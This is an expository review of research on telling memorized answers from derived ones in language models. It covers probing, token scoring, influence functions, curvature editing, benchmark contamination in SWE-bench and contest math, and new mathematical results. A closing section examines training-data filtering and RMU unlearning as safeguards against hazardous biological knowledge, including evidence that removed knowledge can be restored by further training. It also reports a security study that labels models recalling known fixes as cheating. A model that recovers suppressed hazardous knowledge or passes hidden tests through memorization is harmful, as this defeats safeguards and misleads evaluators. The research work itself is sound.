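The two results do not necessarily conflict. Xia and colleagues trained with a very low learning rate and a penalty for moving away from the original model, and they measured only the last layer. The training settings for the version Nabi tested are unknown. Two quite different directions can also separate the same questions. Nabi calculated the direction in two ways within a single model, and both results separated the questions almost perfectly, although their average similarity was only 0.85. Nabi's figures therefore show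 that the direction can turn a long way, but not that the old one stopped separating the questions. Anyone who uses such a direction as a recall detector should recalculate it, or at least check it, after each round of training.

### Scoring each token against the training data

*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces STIM, a method for finding recall within the trace. STIM checks whether the tokens to which the model assigns high probability at a given point are also the ones that often appear in similar contexts in the training data.

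For each token in a trace, STIM takes the 20 tokens to which the model gave the highest probabilities at that point. It then counts how often each of them occurs in the training data together with certain words from the context, and calculates the rank correlation between the probabilities and the counts. It does this for three kinds of context:

- local: the words immediately before the token
- mid-range: the words that mattered most in the part of the answer already written
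- long-range: the words that mattered most in the question

In one example, the model OLMo 2 had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list. It wrote that pitanga was "appearing 5 times", which was wrong. For the token "5", the local score compares the model's probabilities with how often the training data contain "appearing 5", "appearing 6" and so on. With invented figures and only five candidates, the calculation looks like this:

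| Candidate | Model's probability | Rank | Count after "appearing" | Rank | Difference d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 1 | 900 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 2 | 500 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 3 | 700 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 4 | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 5 | 200 | 4 | 1 |

For n candidates without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

This token's local score was 0.81, its mid-range score was 0.24, and its long-range score was 0.03. Li and colleagues conclude that the model followed a common phrase instead of counting. The local score fits that explanation but does not prove it, because a model that miscounted for another reason might still rank the other numbers by how common they are.

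STIM uses the highest of the three scores, which makes chance correlations look stronger. With 20 candidates, the highest of three random, independent scores would still average about 0.19. The reported scores are well above that. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the average was 0.46 for word problems and 0.38 for a task about capital letters.

To test the method, the researchers collected traces that led to wrong answers and used a second model to find the first faulty step. GPT-4o then marked the wrong tokens in that step. STIM only had to find wrong tokens within a step already known to be faulty. For word problems, the highest-scoring token was wrong in 41–46% of cases, compared with 13–16% for a token picked at random. (These are ranges because the study reports two measures that should be identical here but differ slightly.) At least one of the top three tokens was wrong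 in 67% of cases, compared with 35% by chance. STIM did worse on counting and capital letters, where the highest-scoring token was wrong in about a fifth of cases.

Picking a token at random is a weak baseline for finding the error. In a step such as "Rick killed 11 * 1111 = 12221 wolves today", the error is almost certainly in a number, but a random pick could land on "Rick", "killed" or the equals sign. A rule that always picked a number would also beat chance, so it is unclear how much the counts from the training data add.

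A high score does not mean that a step is wrong, either, since correct steps scored higher than incorrect ones on ordinary problems. The reverse was true on problems the researchers had made unusual, for instance by writing the numbers in binary. For the 7-billion-parameter model, correct and incorrect steps averaged 0.39 and 0.36 on ordinary problems, and 0.44 and 0.47 on unusual ones. Li and colleagues suggest that common patterns help a model with familiar material and mislead it elsewhere. This agrees with the results on altered riddles, but we can't infer much about any single step from such small differences.

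Their accuracy figures also bear on whether traces help recall. When the 13-billion-parameter model had to capitalize a book title in the standard way, it was right 87.5% of the time without a trace and 26.7% with one. On calculations, a trace raised accuracy from 33.3% to 89.8%. The researchers think that the model could recall the familiar titles directly and that spelling out the steps gave it more chances to make a mistake. If so, a trace can interfere with recalling something the model has stored, which the weak form of the retrieval-cue hypothesis allows but the strong form does not predict.

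### Tracing answers to documents

STIM counts phrases, so it cannot tell which documents taught the model to answer a question. The direct way to find out would be to remove a document, train the model again and see how the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues therefore estimated the effect with influence functions, for two models from the company Cohere with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In simplified form, the influence of a document on an answer is

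I = ∇log p(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(document)

∇ is the gradient, the change in the weights that would most quickly make a text more likely. The influence is positive if the change that makes the document more likely also makes the answer more likely. H describes how sharply the model's overall error responds to changes in the weights, and dividing by it emphasises changes that do little harm elsewhere. A score of 1 means the document raises the logarithm of the answer's probability by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

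For each model, the researchers ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%.

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample that contained the result of a step, but these were not among the most influential. For questions about the slope of a line, material on how to calculate a slope did rank highly, such as a short program that computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Such documents were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions for the smaller model and for all 20 for the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, as one would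 expect if the model had learned a method that works for any numbers. This was mostly not the case for factual questions, or for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning.

This is among the best evidence that some traces do more than retrieve stored solutions, but it is weaker evidence about the individual steps. A memorized fact can have no influential documents if it is very common. If 10,000 documents state that 7 − 4 = 3, removing any one of them makes almost no difference, even if the model has memorized the answer.

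Ruis and colleagues themselves point out that their sample of 2.5 billion tokens is a small part of the training data, so it might have missed rare documents that matter most for reasoning. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. For the larger model, the top documents also accounted for a greater share of the total influence on mathematical questions than on factual ones, even though reasoning should draw a little on each of many documents. They suggest that this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorize it, but they also say that the result may be noise.

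Controlled training experiments give some support to the idea that models learn procedures from examples of them. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that training first on data generated by simple algorithms improved particular skills in algorithmic tasks, and that the kind of data determined which skills improved. The study varied the training data directly, so it did not have to rely on estimates of influence.

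### Removing what few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the AI interpretability company Goodfire try to separate memorization from reasoning in a model's weights. Their method uses the curvature of the loss. The loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and its curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a particular way.

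Changing the weights that store a memorized passage sharply raises the loss on that passage but hardly affects other texts. Suppose that changing the weights in one direction gives a curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises, of 100 for a single passage in 1,000 and zero for the rest. Changing them in another direction disturbs a mechanism that every passage uses and gives a curvature of 5 for each. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature is 0.1 in the first direction and 5 in the second. Over a large collection of text, memorized material should therefore lie in directions with low average curvature.

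To find those parts of the model, the researchers split each weight matrix W into simple components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ · uᵢvⱼᵀ, with the curvature of each component estimated as λᵢ · μⱼ

Each component responds to a pattern vⱼ in its input and produces a pattern uᵢ in its output. The number μⱼ is large if vⱼ is strong in many texts, and λᵢ is large if the loss is sensitive to uᵢ. The researchers estimated both from about 20 million tokens. In three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, they kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

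The edit sharply reduced the model's ability to recite passages it had memorized. Before the edit, the model continued 99.9% of the test passages word for word. Afterward, it did so for 3.4% of passages from the training data and 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations. With an earlier method, which has to be trained on examples of what to forget, the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. A simpler edit that ignores curvature and deletes the smallest components of the matrices did about as well, at 3.0% and 17.5%, so these results alone do not show that the original edit works because it uses curvature.

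The results were clearer for an image classifier trained with random labels on a tenth of its pictures. It could learn those labels only by memorizing them. The edit reduced the share of these pictures given their random label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share given their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Deleting the smallest components restored the true label for only 58.9%.

The same edit to the language model affected other tasks very unevenly.

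| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Continuing memorized passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Mathematics suffered more than factual recall, and one word problem shows what went wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same trace as the original up to the final sum, correctly finding 80 and 160 sheep, but then wrote that 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 instead of 260. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the work, compares this to the way people rely on memorized multiplication tables in mental arithmetic. On that view, a trace can be a real derivation whose individual steps depend on recall.

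Merullo and colleagues avoid claiming this. Components with low curvature might also contain precise mechanisms for arithmetic that few texts need. Their results on facts suggest they are right to be cautious. The model's accuracy on the chief executives of companies, a rare kind of fact in the training data, fell by 78%, while its accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed, even though both kinds of fact have to be recalled. The edit seems to separate what the model rarely uses from what it often uses, which only partly matches the difference between recalled and derived answers.

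### Access and validation

Outsiders can't use any of these methods on a model they can reach only through a chat window. Developers could apply all of them to their own models, but the methods differ in cost and in how well researchers have tested them.

| Method | What it needs | What researchers tested it against |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning direction | Activations | GPT-4o's labels for questions, and accuracy after steering |
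| STIM | Token probabilities and a searchable copy of the training data | Wrong tokens that GPT-4o had marked |
| Influence functions | Weights, training data and a great deal of computation | Accuracy after removing influential documents and training again |
| Curvature | Weights and a sample of text | Memorized passages and random image labels |

The biggest limitation is the need for training data. In 2025 Li and colleagues knew of only two families of language models with fully open and searchable training data, OLMo and Pythia, and Pythia solved fewer than 5% of GSM8K problems. With influence functions, ranking all the training data for one question would also take about as much computation as training the model, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample. Their retraining check was also on a smaller scale. When they removed influential documents from the data used to fine-tune a model, accuracy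 fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

The curvature method is the only one of the four that researchers tested on material the model was known to have memorized. For contrast, Merullo and colleagues also included a made-up language, similar to pig Latin, whose rules appear only in the prompt. Their edit changes the whole model, so it can show which kinds of task depend on certain weights but not where a particular answer came from.

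No study here tested its method on a set of correct answers in which some were known to be recalled and others derived. Researchers could build such a set by inventing problems and training an open model on some of them, giving the answers but no material for working them out. The other problems would be new to the model, and it could solve them only by a method it had learned. If the two kinds of problem looked alike, a detector that separated recalled answers from derived ones would be far more convincing than one that only separates word problems from trivia questions.

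## Deployed models: memorized answers and new results

A few answers from commercial models contain strong clues about whether the model recalled or derived them. Sometimes a model writes something it could hardly have worked out from the question, which suggests recall. At other times it solves a problem that nobody had solved before, which suggests derivation.

### The right answer to the wrong sum

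Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the company's tests of the model, includes a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The task is to find the probability that a random subset of the positive divisors of 2025 is nonempty and has 2025 as its least common multiple, write it in lowest terms as m/n, and give m + n.

Because 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², it has 15 divisors, which form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. A subset has the right least common multiple if it includes at least one multiple of 3⁴ and at least one multiple of 5². Of the 15 divisors, 12 are not multiples of 3⁴, 10 are not multiples of 5², and 8 are multiples of neither. Subtracting the subsets that lack a multiple of 3⁴ and those that lack a multiple of 5², then adding back the ones subtracted twice, gives

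2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904

The model reached this total, although it swapped the labels on 2¹² and 2¹⁰ along the way. It then mistakenly subtracted 1 for the empty set, which the formula had already excluded. This made the probability 27,903/32,768, which is in lowest terms, so the model's own working gives m + n = 60,671. The model wrote out the sum of 27,903 and 32,768 but gave the result as 237, the correct answer to the problem.

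Anthropic takes this as a sign of memorization, but the model could also have corrected the mistaken subtraction and reduced the fraction without writing either step down. It had already written 27,904, and without the subtraction the fraction is 27,904/32,768 = 109/128, which gives 109 + 128 = 237. The maze experiments showed that models can do useful processing that never appears in the text, and models often recover from errors that researchers insert into their traces. Here, though, the model would have had to restore the missing 1, reduce the fraction and add the two parts within the few tokens between the sum and the answer. It may also have known that answers to this examination are always whole numbers below 1,000, which would have ruled out 60,671 but not identified 237 as the answer.

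Recall is the more likely explanation, because Anthropic searched the training data and found reworded questions from the exam, official solutions and model-generated answers that its filters had missed. One filter removed documents with five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. Another removed documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences matched a test. A web page discussing a single problem in different wording would pass both. The model scored 92.77% on the 2025 exam without tools, and Anthropic warns that contamination may have inflated this score.

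Changing the number in the question would separate the explanations further. With 675, which is 3³ × 5², the correct probability is 3,392/4,096 = 53/64, so the answer is 117. Suppose that the model again subtracted 1 by mistake:

| Final answer for 675 | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| 237 | Memory of the original problem |
| 117 | A calculation that the model did not write down |
| 7,487 | The written steps, including the mistake |

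### Passing a test that the task does not explain

Programming tests can accidentally reveal that a model has memorized an answer. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks based on real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and its changes must pass tests that it cannot see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In many cases, the hidden tests required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function.

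A model cannot deduce an arbitrary name from a task that leaves it out, so passing one of these tests suggests that the model had memorized the name or guessed it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and its hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not ask for. The model's trace reads: "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." Django added the parameter in version 4.1, and OpenAI concludes that the model had information from the release notes.

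The trace is good evidence that the model recalled part of the solution. It remembered that the parameter existed but still had to write code that made it work. It may have learned the name from Django's documentation without seeing the fix. A programmer who uses a current version of Django might also know the name and would have the same unfair advantage on a task set in 2022. Some of the 31 successes may not have come from memory. OpenAI says of another task that some models might come up with the required function name, `get_annotation`, on their own.

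### Asking models to recite the fix

OpenAI looked for contamination more systematically by having GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the set. GPT-5 received the task's number and description, the original programmers' fix and the hidden tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details from the other model, and could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and OpenAI's researchers read the examples they published.

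| Model | What the published prompt gave it | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task number and part of the bug report | The method to change and the new condition |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task number and the purpose of the change | The file, the method, a comment and four lines of code |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The task number | Details of the bug report and the complete fix, with line numbers |

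The Gemini example is the most convincing because the model could not have derived its answer from the prompt. The task number, `django__django-11099`, identifies the project but gives no information about the bug. The model still described the bug, a rule that allowed usernames to end with a line break, and gave the exact change in both places where the rule appeared.

The other two examples are weaker than OpenAI suggests. GPT-5.2's prompt already said that the program should not query the database when the username is missing. The model added that the same should apply to a missing password, which matches the real fix. OpenAI says the model produced the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the new lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another name, so its version would reject some valid logins. The model probably remembered something about the fix, but it could have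 worked out much of this answer from the prompt.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the code below it word for word, which is clear verbatim recall. But the fix was to delete those lines, which had been in earlier versions of the program, so the model could have memorized them without seeing the fix. A model working on the task can read them in the code anyway.

OpenAI published selected examples but no rate, so its audit does not show how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized. The audit also excluded reasoning models from the questioning. In addition, a model that can recite a fix on request may still solve the task by working through the code. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases there, and no model recited a complete fix.

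OpenAI later withdrew this recommendation. In an audit titled *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, while a panel of software engineers found 249.

Leading models' scores on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of them must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Others have tests that require details the task leaves out, so a model has to guess or remember them. The audit looked for faulty tasks, so it doesn't show how many of these passes came from memory.

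### Screening scores for memorization

A developer can also try to find the memorized solutions and recalculate the score without them. Anthropic did this in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners. A Claude model compared each solution with the original fix and estimated the probability that the solution came from memory. It looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked, or the same unusual comments, and was instructed to ignore similarities that any competent solution would share. A simpler program also checked for copied comments.

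Anthropic removed a problem if any attempt by any of the models it compared looked memorized, then repeated the calculation with stricter and looser thresholds. A threshold of 0.7 removed 8–15% of the problems in each of three sets. Before any problems were removed, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 80.8%. Removing the suspect problems narrowed the gap between the two models by at most 3.5 percentage points on any of the three sets. Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement.

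The conclusion is reasonable for copied solutions, but a model could pass the screen by recalling the idea behind a fix and writing it in its own way. Anthropic's results also suggest some memorization. As Anthropic put more of the suspect problems back, Claude Mythos Preview's score stayed about the same while the older models' scores fell, which the company says is consistent with the new model having memorized some of the harder problems. Anthropic's private programming tests are better evidence against memorization, because the model made similar gains there on problems that were in no training data.

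In one suspect case, the model worked out a solution, built it and tested it. It seemed to recall the original fix only after that, and it reproduced that fix's helper functions exactly. Its own solution may have acted as a cue, because by then the model's text closely resembled the context in which the original would have appeared in training. The case also shows that a model can work on a derivation even when it has memorized the answer. A screen that checks only the final code would classify the whole attempt as memorized.

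Endor Labs, a software security company, found a higher rate on a different kind of task. It gave Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, 200 coding tasks and judged that it had cheated on 38, almost always by recalling a known fix from training. Each task involves code that was once part of a security fix, although the model is not told this. Endor Labs counts recovering the fix from memory, the web or the project's own history as cheating. "Cheating" is an odd word for recall, since a model may be unable to avoid remembering something, and the company accepts that no instruction can prevent it. Like Anthropic, Endor Labs uses a language model to judge the answers, so both results depend on how well that model can tell a remembered fix from an obvious one.

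Training on a test's questions and answers does not always raise a model's score. Anthropic found that most of the questions and answers in CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts from scientific papers, were in its training data. Its researchers therefore altered 100 questions so that the answers changed, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. The altered questions may have been slightly easier, but if memorized answers had helped much, the models should have scored lower on them. Anthropic left out the results for MMMU-Pro, another test of images and text, because it could not write enough equally hard variants.

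Anthropic also estimated how many answers Claude Mythos Preview had memorized from BrowseComp, a test that asks for obscure facts and normally requires long web searches. Without search or its separate thinking mode, the model answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. Some of those responses ran to more than 5,000 tokens and worked through possibilities one by one. Among shorter responses, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorization.

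The figure could be too low, so it is not an upper bound. Calderon and colleagues found that models can recall some stored facts only when they write a trace, so the longer responses may also have ended in recall. The figure could also be too high, because a short response can contain a lucky guess or a quick deduction.

### Unpublished physics problems

New problems avoid many of these difficulties. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research problems in theoretical physics whose answers, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had published. An expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in about a day or less. Contributors often took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. The researchers asked for numerical results that were easy to check and hard to guess.

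Five models worked as agents that could write and run programs. Each model attempted all 50 problems once with web search and once without. The table shows how many it solved.

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Some experts had used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so the researchers cannot rule out that answers leaked to a developer. The researchers first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, but the experts then checked their own solutions and found subtle errors. The model's answer was right in each of these cases. A model that had memorized leaked solutions would have reproduced the errors, so a leak is unlikely to explain the scores.

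The test also has a fixed number of problems, and the researchers kept both those that AI could solve and those it could not. A single famous proof does not show how often a model failed at similar problems. On this test, GPT-6 Astra failed one problem in 50, which asked it to find the equation that produced a given curve.

The weaker models' errors resemble those on altered contest problems, where models apply a familiar solution to a problem it no longer fits. One question asks for the Page time in a theoretical model of black holes with four spacetime dimensions, while a published paper gives the equations for five. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the paper's five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. Here the models had probably looked the method up rather than remembered it.

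Chandra and colleagues also infer from the scores without web search that the models had memorized large parts of the research literature. The models did almost as well without the web as with it, even though many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature that the prompts usually did not include. One problem uses notation that, in the researchers' view, no human could understand without reading the paper it refers to.

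Recall is the natural explanation when a problem depends on one paper's notation. A strong model might have solved other problems without the web by deriving the formulas from basic physics. The comparison between results with and without the web is also imprecise, because each model made only one attempt in each setting. GLM 5.3 did better without the web largely because it made a sign error in its attempt with the web, and the error spread through a group of linked problems.

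These results therefore combine recall and derivation. The final numbers were new, so the models had to calculate them. But the researchers describe the problems as applying known techniques to extend an existing result, so the models could have recalled much of the method.

### Solved problems on a list of open ones

A problem seems an even safer test if nobody has solved it, which can be hard to establish. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, and Weil deleted the announcement.

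The model had searched the literature, so this was not recall from training. But it shows how recall could be mistaken for discovery. The papers were public, and a model trained on them could have reproduced their arguments without a search. If the specialists who keep a list of open problems have missed a published solution, a reader who checks only the list will think the result is new.

AI systems have since solved problems that really were open. Chandra and colleagues cite examples including Erdős problem 728 and Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Bloom was one of the mathematicians who wrote a commentary on the conjecture's disproof.

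### Results that contradict the training data

An overlooked solution is much less plausible when a whole field depends on the problem. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of values to n yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, there is some fixed fraction of n, such as n/10, below which no method can reduce the exponent.

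Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so it falls below any fixed fraction of n, such as n/1,000, once n is large enough. The algorithm also counts the assignments that satisfy the conditions, which is a harder problem. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October 2026, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI's model independently reached a similar result. The reference list of *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) dates the first version of OpenAI's preprint to 17 October.

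The training data would have led a model to expect that no such algorithm exists. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds, if not thousands, of published results depend on the hypothesis. Each of these results assumes that there is no such algorithm. A published refutation would have undermined all of them, so specialists would hardly have missed it the way they missed the solutions to some of Erdős's problems. Brunner and colleagues now work with a weaker hypothesis that the new algorithms don't refute.

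A model can also imitate the style of a proof without proving anything, but both companies produced versions of these proofs that passed verification in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The remaining risk is that the computer verified a different statement from the one intended. Szeider checked OpenAI's version for this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the statement is correct, although its bound is slightly weaker than the one in the paper.

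Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than trying every assignment until the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input, so nobody could have found the algorithm by running programs and noticing that one was fast. Its value lies entirely in the argument that it eventually beats every exponential rate, and that argument was not in the literature.

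A result from a different area supports the same point. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an article in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument and that the argument also passed computer checks.

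The literature a model could have learned from included a claim of the opposite answer. In 2023 the mathematician Per Enflo posted what he presented as a proof that every such operator has an invariant subspace. The literature also included useful counterexamples, which Enflo and Charles Read had constructed in other kinds of infinite-dimensional space by the 1980s. A model could have recalled how those constructions work, but not a counterexample in a Hilbert space.

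### New answers from an old technique

Recent records for elliptic curves show that a new result can come from a known method. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank measures how many independent solutions it has in whole numbers or fractions. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from a rank of at least 29 to at least 32. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

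Nobody had found the record curves before, so no model could have memorized them. But a model that had memorized the technique could find a new curve by applying it to enough candidates. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is different because no known technique was thought capable of producing it.

The proofs and the physics problems together rule out the strong form of the retrieval-cue hypothesis as a general explanation, because there were no existing solutions to recall. But the models may still have recalled most of the parts of their solutions, and a trace of 14 million tokens offers many chances for one recalled method to cue another.

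It is hard to tell from the finished papers how much the models recalled. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT cites 92 earlier works, on subjects as far apart as tensor networks and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. But the company's researchers worked with Claude on the presentation after the model had found the algorithm, so a reference may be the source of an idea or may have been added after the model worked the idea out for itself. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* also cites Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass's "elementary refutation" of the hypothesis, which they posted in November. If simpler tools were enough, the difficulty may have been more in finding the right combination of tools than in inventing new ones.

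The physics problems suggest a way to measure how much a model relies on remembered methods. The expected solution to one of them uses a construction from a paper posted in May 2026. A model whose training ended before then could not have recalled it from that paper. If the model solved the problem without web access, it must have worked out the construction or pieced it together from earlier research. Researchers could compare a model's scores on many such problems with its scores on equally hard problems whose methods appeared before its training ended. A large gap would mean that the model relied heavily on remembered methods, even when every final answer was new.

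## Dangerous knowledge: stored, recovered or newly composed

Whether a model remembers an answer or works it out also affects how a developer can stop it from giving dangerous help. Biological and chemical weapons are a particular concern, and one precaution is to make sure a model lacks the knowledge they require.

Suppose, as a harmless example, that conservationists want to hide the only valley where a rare orchid grows. A model trained on a botanist's report that names the valley may give the name when asked. It may instead be able to give the name only after a reasoning trace that goes through the botanist's other finds. A model whose training data never connected the valley with the orchid may still be able to infer the location from the soil and altitude the plant needs and where the two occur together. These three cases correspond to what Calderon and colleagues call direct recall,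 recall with thinking, and inference without encoding.

| How the model reaches the fact | Filtering the training data | Removing knowledge after training | Checking traces and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a stored fact directly | Works if the filter finds the documents | Works if the removal is thorough | Can catch the answer |
| Recovers a stored fact by reasoning | Works if the filter finds the documents | Must cover the trace as well as the answer | Can catch the fact in the trace |
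| Composes the fact from harmless material | Fails unless the filter removes that material too | Has no stored fact to remove | Can catch the conclusion |

Checks on traces and answers work only when the developer runs the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it no longer controls how people run the model, so any protection has to be in the weights.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They left the data unfiltered for one model and, for the others, removed documents on areas of biology that can serve both medicine and weapons. Their strict filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training data and 9% of those in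 a smaller, higher-quality set for the final stage. A milder version sent the flagged documents in the final set to a classifier, which restored nearly half of them.

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to hazardous knowledge. In one version, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answers without showing it the options. The filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

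The ignorance was also fairly durable. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on relevant text, and the models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times what models with the best safeguards added after training could withstand, though the researchers acknowledge that it is still not very much in absolute terms.

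Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they had the resources to train, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. With medical tokens removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computation.

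The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology and about as well in other subjects. Its written answers to medical questions were far less coherent, relevant and correct than the unfiltered model's. Some were irrelevant or repetitive; one called bone cysts a type of bacteria and then kept repeating "bacteria". Others read fairly well but were false. The effect of filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging, although even the largest model was tiny by commercial standards.

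A filter can also miss scraps of text that turn out to matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French even though its developers had trained it on English documents. Some of those documents contained short French phrases. Before concluding that a model has composed a missing fact, researchers should check whether a few sentences got past the filter.

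Filtering limits only the knowledge stored in a model's weights. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models could use it. A filtered model with a search tool might look up what it never learned, although so could a person with the same tool. Filtering also seems less suited to changing how a model behaves. In other researchers' experiments, models that had seen less toxic text in training were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because only a small share of documents contains them.

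### Does unlearning erase knowledge?

Training a large model again is expensive, so developers would like to remove knowledge from a finished one. Researchers call this unlearning. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), adjusts the weights to reduce

‖h(x) − c·u‖² + γ · ‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²

where x is text to forget, y is text to keep, h gives the activations in one layer of the changed model, and h₀ gives those of the original. The vector u is random, c sets its size, and γ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless pattern, while the second keeps them as they were on other text. Nothing in the formula requires the stored fact to disappear, as long as the model can no longer use it in the usual way.

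Rathi and Radford found signs that much of the knowledge remains after unlearning. They applied RMU to an unfiltered model and compared it with their filtered ones. At first, the unlearned model was much worse than the filtered models at predicting medical text. But with further training on medical text, it matched the unfiltered model after a thirteenth as many tokens as the model trained without medical tokens needed. A model that had lost the knowledge should not catch up so much faster than one that never had it.

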